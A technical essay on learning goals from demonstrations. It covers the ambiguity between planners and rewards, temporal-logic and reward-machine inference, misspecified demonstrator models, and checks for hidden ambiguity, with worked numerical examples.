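This argument needs a language that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or flipping the signs of its planner and reward, adds at most c to the length of the pair's description. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the best action takes only a short loop. The condition matters because someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely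 long code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such languages.

For example, suppose c is 500 bits and the correct pair is 10,000 bits longer than the simplest one. If the prior halves the probability for each extra bit, every degenerate pair is at least 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the correct pair.

The behaviour that fits the correct pair of planner and reward also fits a pair in which the reward is reversed. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). The two pairs have nearly the same length, because flipping two signs takes very little code. A simplicity prior may favour one of them by a few bits, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the correct one.

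Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game between Alice and Bob to show that opposite goals can explain the same action. Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives in this situation, yet calling makes sense under either. In practice we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour also requires assumptions about how people plan.

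Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If long running times count against a pair, the indifferent planner still does well because it takes no longer to run than π itself. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but one can still use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

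### The part that remains a conjecture

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that any pair people would accept as a sensible account of someone's goals and biases is much more complex.

One reason they give is that biases are complicated. In anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to specify the strength of every such effect. Another reason is that people disagree about which behaviour is biased. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing a pair therefore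 requires knowing whose judgement to follow, and the observed policy does not contain that information.

The complexity of a person's biases is weak evidence for the conjecture by itself, because the person's policy already reflects those biases and is just as complicated. The conjecture is about how much complexity the pair adds to that of the policy. If the brain has fairly separate parts for wanting and planning, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might already contain both parts, and extracting them might take little extra code. The conjecture would then be false, but a preference for simplicity still wouldn't pick out the correct pair, because that pair would be roughly as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own negative.

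### The same argument for formulas

What follows is an argument by analogy, not a published theorem. Let a planner take a specification, instead of a reward, and return a policy. A perfect planner makes the probability of satisfying the specification as high as possible, and an anti-planner makes it as low as possible. Each of the pairs then has a counterpart:

| Planner | Partner in the reward version | Partner in the formula version |
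|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the goal | Zero everywhere | "True" |
| Perfect (greedy, for rewards) | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | "At every step, do what π does" |
| Anti-planner (anti-greedy, for rewards) | The negative of that reward | "At some step, do something π does not do" |
| −p, where p is the real planner | −R, where R is the real reward | ¬φ, where φ is the real formula |

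All four pairs reproduce the observed behaviour. The perfect planner follows π because only π guarantees that its formula is satisfied, and the anti-planner follows π because only π guarantees that its own formula is violated. If the learner may consider any computable planner and any computable set of traces, each of the first three pairs needs only a short addition to a program for π, as before.

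A badly informed robot can also fail when the goal is yes-or-no. Suppose each action has only one possible outcome and there are N feasible traces. Whatever strategy the robot uses, even a random one, it produces at least one of these traces with probability 1/N or less. If the true specification contains only that trace, the robot fails with probability at least 1 − 1/N at a task that a better-informed robot could always do.

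Rewards and formulas differ when the demonstrator acts at random. Suppose someone takes one route 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, although the two are equally likely by chance. A reward can represent that preference as a difference between two numbers. A formula that accepts both routes can't, so the planner has to supply the percentages. Using formulas therefore makes it harder to explain every detail of someone's behaviour as part of their goal, but the indifferent planner and the negated formula still fit the behaviour just as well.

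### What a small grammar excludes

The grammar behind the drying rule is too small to describe most routes, so it usually can't express "do exactly what was done". It can express "true", for example as H(red → red), and both H ¬red, "never touch lava", and its negation P red, "touch lava at some point". In the experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added the lava and recharge rules to every candidate, so the exact negation of a candidate was never in the class.

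No restriction on formulas can exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner fits the data with any formula. The learner avoids it only because its demonstrator model ties behaviour to the goal.

A small grammar has no short way to turn a policy into a formula that restates it, so it is not a reasonable language in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and their theorem doesn't apply. But the grammar, like the invented language in which the correct pair has the code "0", avoids the theorem by building in a view about which answers are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observation alone.

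The exclusion is an assumption, and for some tasks it is wrong. Someone entering a door code, for example, wants to press those keys in that order. If the grammar can't describe a sequence, the learner has to find a looser rule, such as "press the 4 at some point". The keypresses are the same whether the person cares about the whole sequence or only about the 4.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran into the sign problem when they derived their score. Suppose that seven of ten demonstrations satisfy a formula with a chance rate of 0.05. Its score is

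7 ln(0.7 / 0.05) + 3 ln(0.3 / 0.95) ≈ 15.0.

The negation has a chance rate of 0.95, and three demonstrations satisfy it. Its score consists of the same two terms, so it is also 15.0. They tie because the method estimates the success rate separately for each formula. It can therefore treat the demonstrator as succeeding 70% of the time at the formula, which is difficult, or 30% of the time at its negation, which random action achieves 95% of the time. The researchers break the tie by requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as chance.

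This requirement is sensible, but demonstrators don't always meet it. Pushing a boat's tiller to the left turns the boat to the right, and a beginner who doesn't know this may steer away from the harbour more reliably than someone moving the tiller at random. The method would infer that the beginner wants to avoid the harbour.

### When mistakes share a pattern

Even if the demonstrator beats chance, a learner can mistake an error for part of the task. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the robot goes through a water tile next to the charger, and a drying tile is a short detour away. The real goal is the strict formula, "recharge, and never while wet", which has a chance rate of 0.05. The demonstrator dries the robot off in seven demonstrations and forgets in three. A lax formula, "recharge", has a chance rate of 0.30 and fits all ten.

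| Formula | Chance rate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: recharge, and never while wet | 0.05 | 7 of 10 | 15.0 |
| Strict, if the demonstrator forgets once more | 0.05 | 6 of 10 | 11.4 |
| Lax: recharge | 0.30 | 10 of 10 | 12.0 |
| Strict with an exception: recharge, and never while wet unless the robot comes straight from the water | 0.08 | 10 of 10 | 25.3 |

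With seven successes, the strict formula beats the lax one by odds of about 20 to 1. The method therefore tolerates quite a few mistakes when the task is hard to do by accident. With one more mistake, the lax formula wins by a little under 2 to 1.

The error in the last row is more harmful. If the grammar can express the exception, the formula that includes it beats the strict one by odds of about 28,000 to 1, and a robot that follows it may charge while wet whenever it steps out of the water next to a charger. The model assumes that failures are scattered by chance. Only 3 percentage points of the 95% chance of failure come from failures that fit the exception, so three failures would all fit it about once in 32,000 times. The learner therefore concludes that the pattern must be deliberate.

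Giving the learner the demonstrator's success rate doesn't fix this. If the rate is set to 0.7 for every formula, the formula with the exception scores 21.7 and is still favored by nearly 800 to 1. A length penalty can fix it if the penalty for the extra clause is more than about 15 bits. But more data make the error worse, because the gap between the scores grows with the number of demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations with the same proportion of mistakes, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

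If the three failures had nothing in common, a formula would have to describe each of them separately, which a small grammar usually couldn't express. A small grammar therefore works well for scattered mistakes but badly for habits, because the short rule that describes a habit can usually be added to the goal.

### How learners model error

Many methods for learning temporal formulas assume that the demonstrations are correct. Those that allow for mistakes make different assumptions about what form the mistakes take.

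DISS, which searches for automata by inventing labelled examples, has a rationality parameter λ that measures how strongly the demonstrator favours actions likely to lead to success. DISS sets λ so that the resulting policy satisfies the candidate goal at a chosen rate. Vazquez-Chanlatte suggests choosing that rate by hand when there are few demonstrations, and estimating it from the fraction that succeed when there are many. DISS doesn't require the demonstrator to be nearly optimal, and it handles bad luck properly because λ affects the choice of actions, not their outcomes. But when outcomes are certain, its model reduces to the two-level model, so it has the same trouble with habits.

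Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, make a different assumption. Their demonstrator always satisfies the formula but may do so inefficiently. Each trace has a cost, such as the length of the route, and the demonstrator's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost at which anyone could do the task. To test a candidate formula, the program looks for a way to satisfy it at a cost below

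(cost of the demonstration) / (1 + δ).

If the learner finds a sufficiently shorter path that satisfies a candidate formula, that formula can't be the goal, because the demonstrator would have been too wasteful. This gives the learner evidence against weak formulas without examples of failure. The conference version, *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), notes that the formula "true" would otherwise fit every demonstration. This test rules out "true" if the demonstrator took a long enough detour.

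The threshold length depends on δ. Suppose someone drives 12 km to a destination 10 km away, and the candidate goal is only to get there. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 10.9 km. The 10 km route is shorter than that, so the learner rejects the candidate and looks for a rule that explains the detour. With δ = 0.25, the threshold is 9.6 km, so the learner keeps the candidate and treats the detour as a mistake.

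Chou and colleagues estimate δ from repeated demonstrations of one task. They fit a statistical distribution to the costs and use its lower end as an estimate of the best possible cost. In a simulated test with 25 demonstrations, they estimated δ as 0.008 when the true value was 0.007, which is suitable because the method needs a slight overestimate. This works if the demonstrator's best attempts come close to the optimum. The method can measure how much someone's performance varies, but it can't measure a mistake they make every time. For example, a driver who has never noticed a shortcut will drive about 12 km every time, so the estimated δ will be tiny and the learner will infer a rule against using the shortcut.

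Their experiments show how much a program can learn when the assumption holds. A simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the program learned everything except that the coffee had to come before the goal, because the most efficient route in that floor plan followed that order anyway. It learned the missing rule from a demonstration on another floor plan, where the robot had to double back for the coffee.

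They also recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality of a robot arm preparing a drink. The arm had to press a button on a tap, pick up a cup, and take it to a customer while keeping it within a range of angles. People were far from efficient at this task, so the researchers set δ to 0.7, which meant a candidate failed only if it could be satisfied at less than about 59% of the demonstrator's cost. The first two candidates allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order. The program rejected both after finding ways to satisfy them at much lower cost, then returned the correct formula on the third attempt. It also ignored an irrelevant region that both demonstrations had passed through.

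In these tests the cost function was known. In a further test, with a simulated quadrotor inspecting a building, the program also had to infer the cost weights. It recovered the weights, the formula's structure and parts of the regions involved from four demonstrations, but with only one it misidentified the building as a place to visit. In general, if the costs are unknown, the program may have to try infinitely many of them and never finish.

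Even when the costs are known, the degenerate formula "do exactly what was done" passes the test. It makes every demonstration perfectly efficient, because no lower-cost behavior satisfies it. Chou and colleagues avoid it by looking for the shortest formula that passes, and they prove that their method finds one if the search can reach the true formula and some other conditions hold. They also sometimes require that the demonstrator visit or avoid a region at extra cost only when the task demands it. Both choices are again assumptions about what people want and how they pursue it.

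### How wrong can the demonstrator model be?

A demonstrator model doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Skalse and Abate study a reward learner that has unlimited data but assumes a different model from the one the demonstrator follows. They work out which errors in the assumed model still let the learner infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies.

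| Model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong value of β | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most common |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong value of α | Some others, with no simple description |

The entry for Boltzmann rationality and optimal policies allows the demonstrator's mistakes to follow almost any pattern, as long as the right action remains the most common one in each state. In the charger example, the demonstrator dries the robot off seven times out of ten. A Boltzmann learner that tracks whether the robot is wet and treats these frequencies as exact would conclude that drying off is better. The two-level formula learner instead adds an exception to the rule, because it must classify the shortcut as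 either acceptable or unacceptable and its model assigns a low probability to the same mistake happening three times. The Boltzmann learner would also reach the wrong conclusion if the demonstrator forgot to dry the robot off more than half the time.

Errors about the discount rate or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. If the learner has either quantity even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large on their scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and it depends on rewards that the learner may have other reasons to reject. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy, but that proof relies on rewards very close to zero, under which the demonstrator has almost no preferences. They think such rewards are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

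These theorems don't cover formulas. The two-level model has no discount rate to get wrong, but it needs the transition probabilities to calculate chance rates. If the strict formula's real chance rate were 0.20 instead of 0.05, its score with seven successes would drop from 15.0 to 5.8, below the lax formula's. But scores change smoothly with the chance rates, so if one candidate on a finite list clearly scores highest, it will still do so after any small enough error. The same would be true of a finite list of rewards.

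There is also some experimental evidence that better models of human irrationality help. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many such models in 2021. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Learning the biases, or assuming them

One remedy for a wrong demonstrator model is to learn a better one from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning the demonstrator model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, they found significant practical difficulties with this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that can get such learning started. One is that the planner is close to noisily rational, and the other is that the learner can first study the planner on examples where the goal is known. Neither assumption contradicts their theorem, because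 both add information from outside the behaviour.

We can see what a learned error model would do for the robot at the charger. Suppose earlier tests, with the drying rule given, have shown that this demonstrator's only mistake is to go straight from the water to the charger. Under the strict formula, all the failures now fall within the exception, which has a chance rate of 0.03. The strict formula's score becomes

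7 ln(0.7 / 0.05) + 3 ln(0.3 / 0.03) ≈ 25.4,

while the formula with the exception still scores 25.3. The odds of 28,000 to 1 against the true goal have disappeared, but the demonstrations now hardly favour either formula. A correct error model stops the learner from being confidently wrong, and something else still has to decide between the two.

Another proposal is to derive the planner from the limits of human thinking. On this view, many biases come from people doing the best they can with limited time and computing power, so a learner with a theory of those limits could predict which mistakes people would make. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it relies on human goals being roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider false.

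They suggest stating the normative assumptions openly and finding out how few are enough. They are hopeful because people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since their theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The disagreement over the Allais paradox shows that people don't share all of these assumptions. A wrong assumption can also make a learner act on a false conclusion with great confidence.

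An engineer could settle the wet robot case by assuming that charging a wet robot is always a mistake. That assumption would select the strict formula, but the engineer would have written the drying rule by hand.

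## When does a restricted set of formulas hide ambiguity instead of resolving it?

A learner can end with one formula because the data ruled out the rest, because a prior ranked the rest lower, or because its concept class never contained them. Only the data resolve the ambiguity. Suppose one engineer assumes that charging a wet robot is always a mistake, while another sees the robot's owner reject a wet recharge. Both end up with a single formula, and the results look the same, but only the second rests on evidence about what the owner wants. If a prior ranked the other formulas lower, the learner can still report them, but if the concept class excluded them, nothing in the output shows that they were left out.

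### Resolving, ranking and excluding

Take the corridor again, where the robot can step on a water tile, then a drying tile, then a recharge tile, or on a plain tile instead at any step. Suppose there are three candidate goals:

- lax: recharge;
- strict: recharge, and never while wet;
- no water: recharge without ever entering the water.

A teacher labels up to two traces. In one, the robot goes through the water, dries off and recharges. The teacher accepts this trace, which rules out "no water". In the other, the robot goes through the water and recharges without drying off. The teacher rejects it, which rules out the lax formula.

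Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the labels under that candidate, which here is 1 if the candidate matches them and 0 if it doesn't. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| How the learner gets its answer | Prior (lax, strict, no water) | Labels it has seen | Posterior (lax, strict, no water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Both | 0, 1, 0 |
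| Ranking | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | The accepted trace only | 0.11, 0.89, 0 |
| Excluding | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | The accepted trace only | 0, 1, 0 |

A learner whose data rule out the lax formula and a learner whose restricted set omits it both assign probability 1 to the strict formula. The second learner has no evidence against the lax formula, but later data can't raise that formula's probability, because Bayes' rule keeps a prior of zero at zero.

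Suppose the owner doesn't mind a wet recharge, and the teacher accepts the second trace too. The ranking learner goes from 89% for the strict formula to 100% for the lax one after a single label. The excluding learner has no candidates left, so the user can at least see that something is wrong. But if nobody labels that trace, the excluding learner keeps reporting the strict formula with certainty.

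A ranking can also hide rival formulas. A program that looks for the smallest formula ranks larger ones lower, but it stops before it reaches them, so the user sees the same output as if they didn't exist.

### How confidence rises without accuracy

Excluding a formula does the most harm when that formula is the true goal. Suppose the owner's goal is the strict formula, but the concept class contains only "lax" and "no water". The demonstrator never fails and takes each of the three acceptable routes equally often. The learner assumes that any demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, choosing evenly among the acceptable traces when it succeeds and evenly among the others when it fails.

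The lax formula accepts four traces, so it gives each a probability of 0.9/4 = 0.225. "No water" accepts two traces and gives each 0.45, but it gives each of the other six only 0.1/6, or about 0.017. Three demonstrations, one along each route, multiply the odds in favour of the lax formula by

0.225³ / (0.45² × 0.1/6) ≈ 3.4.

| Demonstrations | Odds for "lax" over "no water" | Posterior probability of "lax" | Traces that "lax" misclassifies |
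|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 1 of 8 |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% | 1 of 8 |
| 30 | 190,000 to 1 | 99.9995% | 1 of 8 |

The learner becomes almost certain of a formula that allows wet recharging, and that formula is no more accurate after 30 demonstrations than after three. The correct, strict formula gives each route a probability of 0.3. If the class had contained it, the 30 demonstrations would have favored it over the lax formula by about 5,600 to 1.

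The same thing happens in larger classes of formulas. With each independent demonstration, the log odds between two candidates grow, on average, by the difference between their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the demonstrator's real behaviour. The posterior probability eventually concentrates on the candidate with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large.

### Why no alarm sounds

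The rescaling step in Bayes' rule hides a poor fit. If every candidate made the data a thousand times less likely, the posterior probabilities would stay the same, because the factor cancels.

A learner that requires exact agreement with the data can run out of candidates only when every formula in the class has misclassified at least one trace. That never happens if the data consist of successes and the class includes "true". Labelled failures make it possible, but it can take many of them. If someone labels ten traces by tossing a coin, about 5,000 of Roy and Huang's 5.1 million formulas will fit all ten labels on average, even though the labels reflect no goal. Finding a formula that fits ten labels is therefore weak evidence that the class contains the right one.

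### Learning a reward machine from a policy

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows a size limit hiding an ambiguity in a real program. The demonstrator's reward comes from a reward machine that the learner can't see. The learner knows the environment and which proposition holds in each of its states, but it doesn't see the rewards or the machine's current state, which the researchers call a node to distinguish it from the environment's states.

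The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy policy, which depends on the environment's state s and the machine's node u. The learner can't observe u, but it can observe the sequence σ of propositions that led up to the present. It therefore works with the prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for every state and every sequence that can lead there:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the node the machine reaches after reading σ.

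Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they produce the same prefix tree policy there. For machines with only one node, this reduces to the usual ambiguity of a memoryless reward.

The program looks for pairs of sequences after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state. The machine must be at different nodes after the two sequences in each pair, because otherwise the policy would be the same. The program passes these requirements to a SAT solver, which tries machines with one node, then two, and so on until one meets them all. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method then fills in the rewards. If the demonstrator acts the same way after two sequences, no requirement puts the machine at different nodes after them.

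Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences up to length

|S| × u_max²

are enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes in the true machine. To see why, run the true machine and the learned one side by side. At each step there is an environment state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned one, which makes at most |S| × u_max² combinations. A longer sequence must repeat a combination, and one can cut out the loop in between without changing where the sequence ends. So if the learned machine wrongly merges two long sequences, it also wrongly merges two sequences within the limit, and the program would have noticed.

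The bound is far larger than the experiments needed. In the first example, a robot patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 cells. The machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but six steps were enough. Shehab and colleagues confirmed this by having the solver list every solution, all of which were the true machine with its nodes renumbered.

| Task | Length of sequences | Nodes | Machine models that fit |
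|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 6 | 4 | 6, all renumberings of the true one |
| The same patrol, with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 4 | The true one, up to renumbering |
| Stack three blocks in configurations a, b and c, in that order | 9 | 3 | 2, both renumberings of the true one |
| Stack the blocks in configuration a, then b, and avoid d | 8 | 4 | More than 1,000 |
| The same task with a smaller limit | 8 | 3 | One, up to renumbering |

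A machine model here means the nodes and transitions without the rewards. The hallway needed longer sequences because the robot has to cross it between rooms and so takes more steps to reach the machine's last node.

### Success and failure in a single node

In the fourth task, a robot that stacks the blocks correctly gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through configuration *d*, it gets 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has a node for the start, one for having reached *a*, one for success and one for failure.

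Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the demonstrator chooses them uniformly at random in both cases. The demonstrator behaves the same way after "a, intermediate, b" as after "a, intermediate, d, b". With four nodes allowed, the solver can therefore connect the last two nodes in many ways without contradicting the data, which is why so many models fit.

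Limiting the machine to three nodes seems to remove the ambiguity, but the resulting machine no longer records whether the robot completed the task or ruined it. The drawings show that the true machine has two end nodes, one that gives a reward of 1 forever and one that gives 0 forever, while the smaller machine has only one. Because the program tries smaller machines first, it would normally stop at three nodes, and the user would never see the thousand alternatives. Shehab and colleagues report both counts.

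The smaller machine is acceptable by their standard, since it produces the same policy as the true one in this environment. It can still make the robot prefer b to d by giving different rewards on the way into the end node. At the experiment's discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it starts, so the machine could give 10 for completing the stack, 0.2 for passing through d, and nothing afterwards. This is potential shaping, which here moves all the reward for success to the step that achieves it. For someone who only wants a robot to stack blocks in the same room, the smaller machine works just as well, and it makes planning slightly easier because there are 180 combinations of state and node to consider instead of 240.

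However, the smaller machine is useless for checking whether the robot did its job. Using it as a specification requires deciding whether its end node is accepting. If the node is accepting, the specification accepts ruined stacks, and if it isn't, the specification rejects correct ones.

The behaviour can also change in a new environment. Suppose the robot moves to a workshop where it can switch itself off and end the run. Under the true machine, a robot that had succeeded would lose its reward of 1 per step by switching off, but a robot that had failed would lose nothing. A machine with one end node can't reproduce this difference with any choice of rewards.

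### The same problem in reward learning

A reward learner's candidate goals can also leave out the person's actual goal. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's candidate goals involves distance to the table. A standard learner still treats the push as evidence about which candidate is correct. Keeping a full probability distribution over the candidates doesn't help, because it gives no probability to goals outside that set.

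Bobu and colleagues want a robot to detect when none of its candidate goals explains a person's input. They use a version of Boltzmann rationality that scores the whole input by its cost under a candidate goal. Most learners fix the parameter β in advance, but theirs infers it together with the goal. If the person seems to act almost at random under every candidate, the inferred β is low for all of them, and the robot can give the input less weight. Bobu and colleagues tested this on demonstrations for a robot arm and in a user study where people physically corrected the arm.

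A low β may also mean that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues point out the opposite error too, in which a wrong goal explains the input fairly well and the robot mistakes a missing goal for a little noise. They expect this to happen more often in richer classes, where it takes more input, and more varied input, to rule out every goal. The corridor is an extreme case. All 30 demonstrations satisfy the lax formula, which random action satisfies only half the time, so a check on the success rate would give the wrong formula a score of 100%.

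A learner can also be wrong about the options the demonstrator had. Suppose ten demonstrations all go through water, and the learner believes that an equally likely dry route was open. "Go through the water" then has a chance rate of 1/2 and is favored over "true" by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. But if a locked door blocked the dry route, the chance rate was really 1, and the demonstrations give no evidence about whether water was part of the goal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman et al., 2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, showed that errors about the available choices can be catastrophic. Enlarging the set of goals doesn't fix this error, because the learner's model of the environment is wrong.

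### Checks for hidden ambiguity

The simplest check for hidden ambiguity is to enlarge the concept class, run the learner again and count the candidates that fit. In the fourth block-stacking task, one extra node raised the count from one machine to more than a thousand. A higher count isn't necessarily a problem, because a large enough class always contains rivals, but it matters where the new candidates disagree with the old answer. Some of these machines differ only in how they connect two nodes that give the same reward, but others record whether the stack is ruined.

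Roy and Huang build this kind of enlargement into their learner, which works through a series of growing classes, keeps every formula that fits, and reports failure if no class contains one. The series is finite, so the learner is guaranteed to find the goal only if the largest class contains it. Bobu and colleagues add that even a complex class may leave out what the person wants, and that a learner that keeps revising its class to suit new data may overfit to the latest input.

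A learner can also report its version space, the set of candidates that agree with all the data so far. Five thousand formulas are too many to read, but a program can list the feasible traces on which they disagree. In the corridor, the ranking learner's two remaining formulas agree on seven of the eight traces. They differ only on whether the robot may recharge while wet, a question an owner can understand without knowing any logic. For reward machines, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) proposes a Bayesian framework that works directly from expert behaviour. A posterior over machines could show the competing machines along with their probabilities.

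Counting the survivors as data come in also shows whether more data are helping. Shehab and colleagues did this with simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each:

| Demonstrations | Machines that fit, ordered stacking | Machines that fit, stacking while avoiding a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not reported |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

These counts include renumberings, so 2 means that only the true machine is left. In the avoidance task, a million demonstrations did not rule out a second machine, which stays at the same node when the robot passes through the forbidden configuration. Twenty steps are enough to produce a pair of sequences that would rule it out, but such pairs are rare because the demonstrator acts at random after reaching that configuration. A user who saw only one of the two machines would have an even chance of getting the one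 that ignores the forbidden configuration.

The third check is to let the learner answer "none of these". In a Bayesian learner, this can be an extra candidate that makes no claim about the goal. In the corridor, it could be a demonstrator who picks each of the eight traces with some fixed but unknown probability, with all combinations of probabilities equally likely beforehand. If trace i occurs nᵢ times in N demonstrations, this candidate gives the data a probability of

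7! × n₁! × n₂! × … × n₈! / (N + 7)!.

Suppose again that the class lacks the strict formula and the demonstrator takes the three acceptable routes equally often. After 30 demonstrations, the lax formula still beats "none of these" by about 2 to 1. After 60, "none of these" wins by about 1,500 to 1, because the demonstrator has never recharged while wet, and the lax formula predicts that a quarter of all successes should include doing so. If the class does contain the strict formula, that formula beats "none of these" by about 20,000 to 1 after 60 demonstrations, so including "none of these" does no harm. A win for "none of these" doesn't identify what is wrong, though, because a demonstrator who doesn't mind recharging wet but always dries off out of habit would produce the same result.

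It also helps to compare the winner's predictions with a simple baseline, because the only machine that fits may still predict behaviour poorly. Shehab and colleagues ran their program on 200 records of thirsty mice in a maze. With two nodes allowed, exactly one machine fitted. In it, the mouse first heads for water and then explores or goes home, which agrees with earlier descriptions of the mice. But the policy the machine predicts is at a distance of 2.66 from the observed one, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. The mice never visited most of the states, which may explain much of the distance between the predicted and observed policies.

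If a teacher is available, the user can test the final formula on fresh traces, as Roy and Huang do. A formula that misclassifies more than 5% of traces has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random tests, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. The test works even if the true goal is outside the class, because it doesn't compare the formula with others. However, it can easily miss errors on traces that are dangerous but rare.

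### When a restriction is justified

Some restrictions encode real knowledge about a task. In many tasks, it doesn't matter how long a proposition stays true. A robot on patrol has visited room A whether it spends one step there or five. Shehab and colleagues call a machine non-stuttering if repeating the proposition that led to a node leaves the machine at that node. In the patrol example, this condition cut the number of sequence pairs the solver had to consider from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solving time from 7.0 seconds to 0.8. The program recovered the true machine with or without the condition, so the restriction did not determine the answer. A limit of three nodes is harder to defend unless someone knows that the task needs only three.

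It is safer to use uncertain knowledge to rank candidates than to exclude them. Suppose the learner in the corridor initially considers the strict formula 1,000 times less likely than the lax one. Each demonstration favours the strict formula by 0.3/0.225, or 4 to 3, so it catches up after about 24 demonstrations. With a prior of zero, it would never catch up. Roy and Huang likewise found that wrong hints never kept their learner from the goal when the hints only ranked the candidates.

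*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) extends the method to a learner that doesn't know which propositions hold in which states. It makes the non-stuttering condition optional, for use when someone knows that duration is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a user applies the condition to a robot that has to hold down a button for three steps. The demonstrator acts differently after one step of pressing than after three, but a non-stuttering machine is at the same node both times. A program that uses the full sequences will find no machine of any size that fits, and the user will learn that the assumption was wrong. But the condition also allows a program to save time by first shortening every run of repeated propositions to one, which may delete the evidence of the mistake.

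## What further evidence tells the remaining formulas apart?

In the corridor, "recharge" and "recharge, and never while wet" differ only in whether the robot may recharge while wet. A careful demonstrator may never show this happening, but the learner can show an example to the robot's owner and ask whether it is acceptable. Roy and Huang's learner relies on such queries. Each one shows a person a trace that satisfies one remaining formula and violates another, so either answer rules out one of the two. Similarly, a taxi driver would never demonstrate driving around empty all day, but can easily reject that behavior when asked about it.

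### From ten labels to one formula

The program works in five steps:

1. A teacher labels ten traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program generates formulas in order of size and keeps those that agree with every label. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
3. It picks another surviving formula, the rival, and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without asking anything.
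4. If there is such a trace, the teacher labels it, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is one of them, the rival takes its place.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no rival is left, then adds larger formulas, up to a maximum size.

To find a trace in step 3, the program first tries up to 5,000 short ones. If none of them separates the formulas, it searches longer traces while keeping track of what each formula still requires. For example, the relative size of "stay on the path until you reach the charger" and "eventually reach the charger" depended on the choice of basic operators. Once the robot steps off the path, it can no longer satisfy the first formula, but it can still satisfy the second by reaching the charger. If it does so at the next step, the trace satisfies only the second formula, so this two-step trace is the one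 to show. That difference doesn't depend on which operators are basic.

Roy and Huang prove that the final hypothesis is equivalent to the teacher's goal if the goal is in the concept class, the teacher labels every trace correctly, and the search in step 3 finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists. Correct labels never rule out the goal, and the program stops only when every surviving formula is equivalent to the hypothesis, so the goal is too. If the program can ask only about feasible traces, the same argument shows that the hypothesis and the goal are equivalent relative to the environment.

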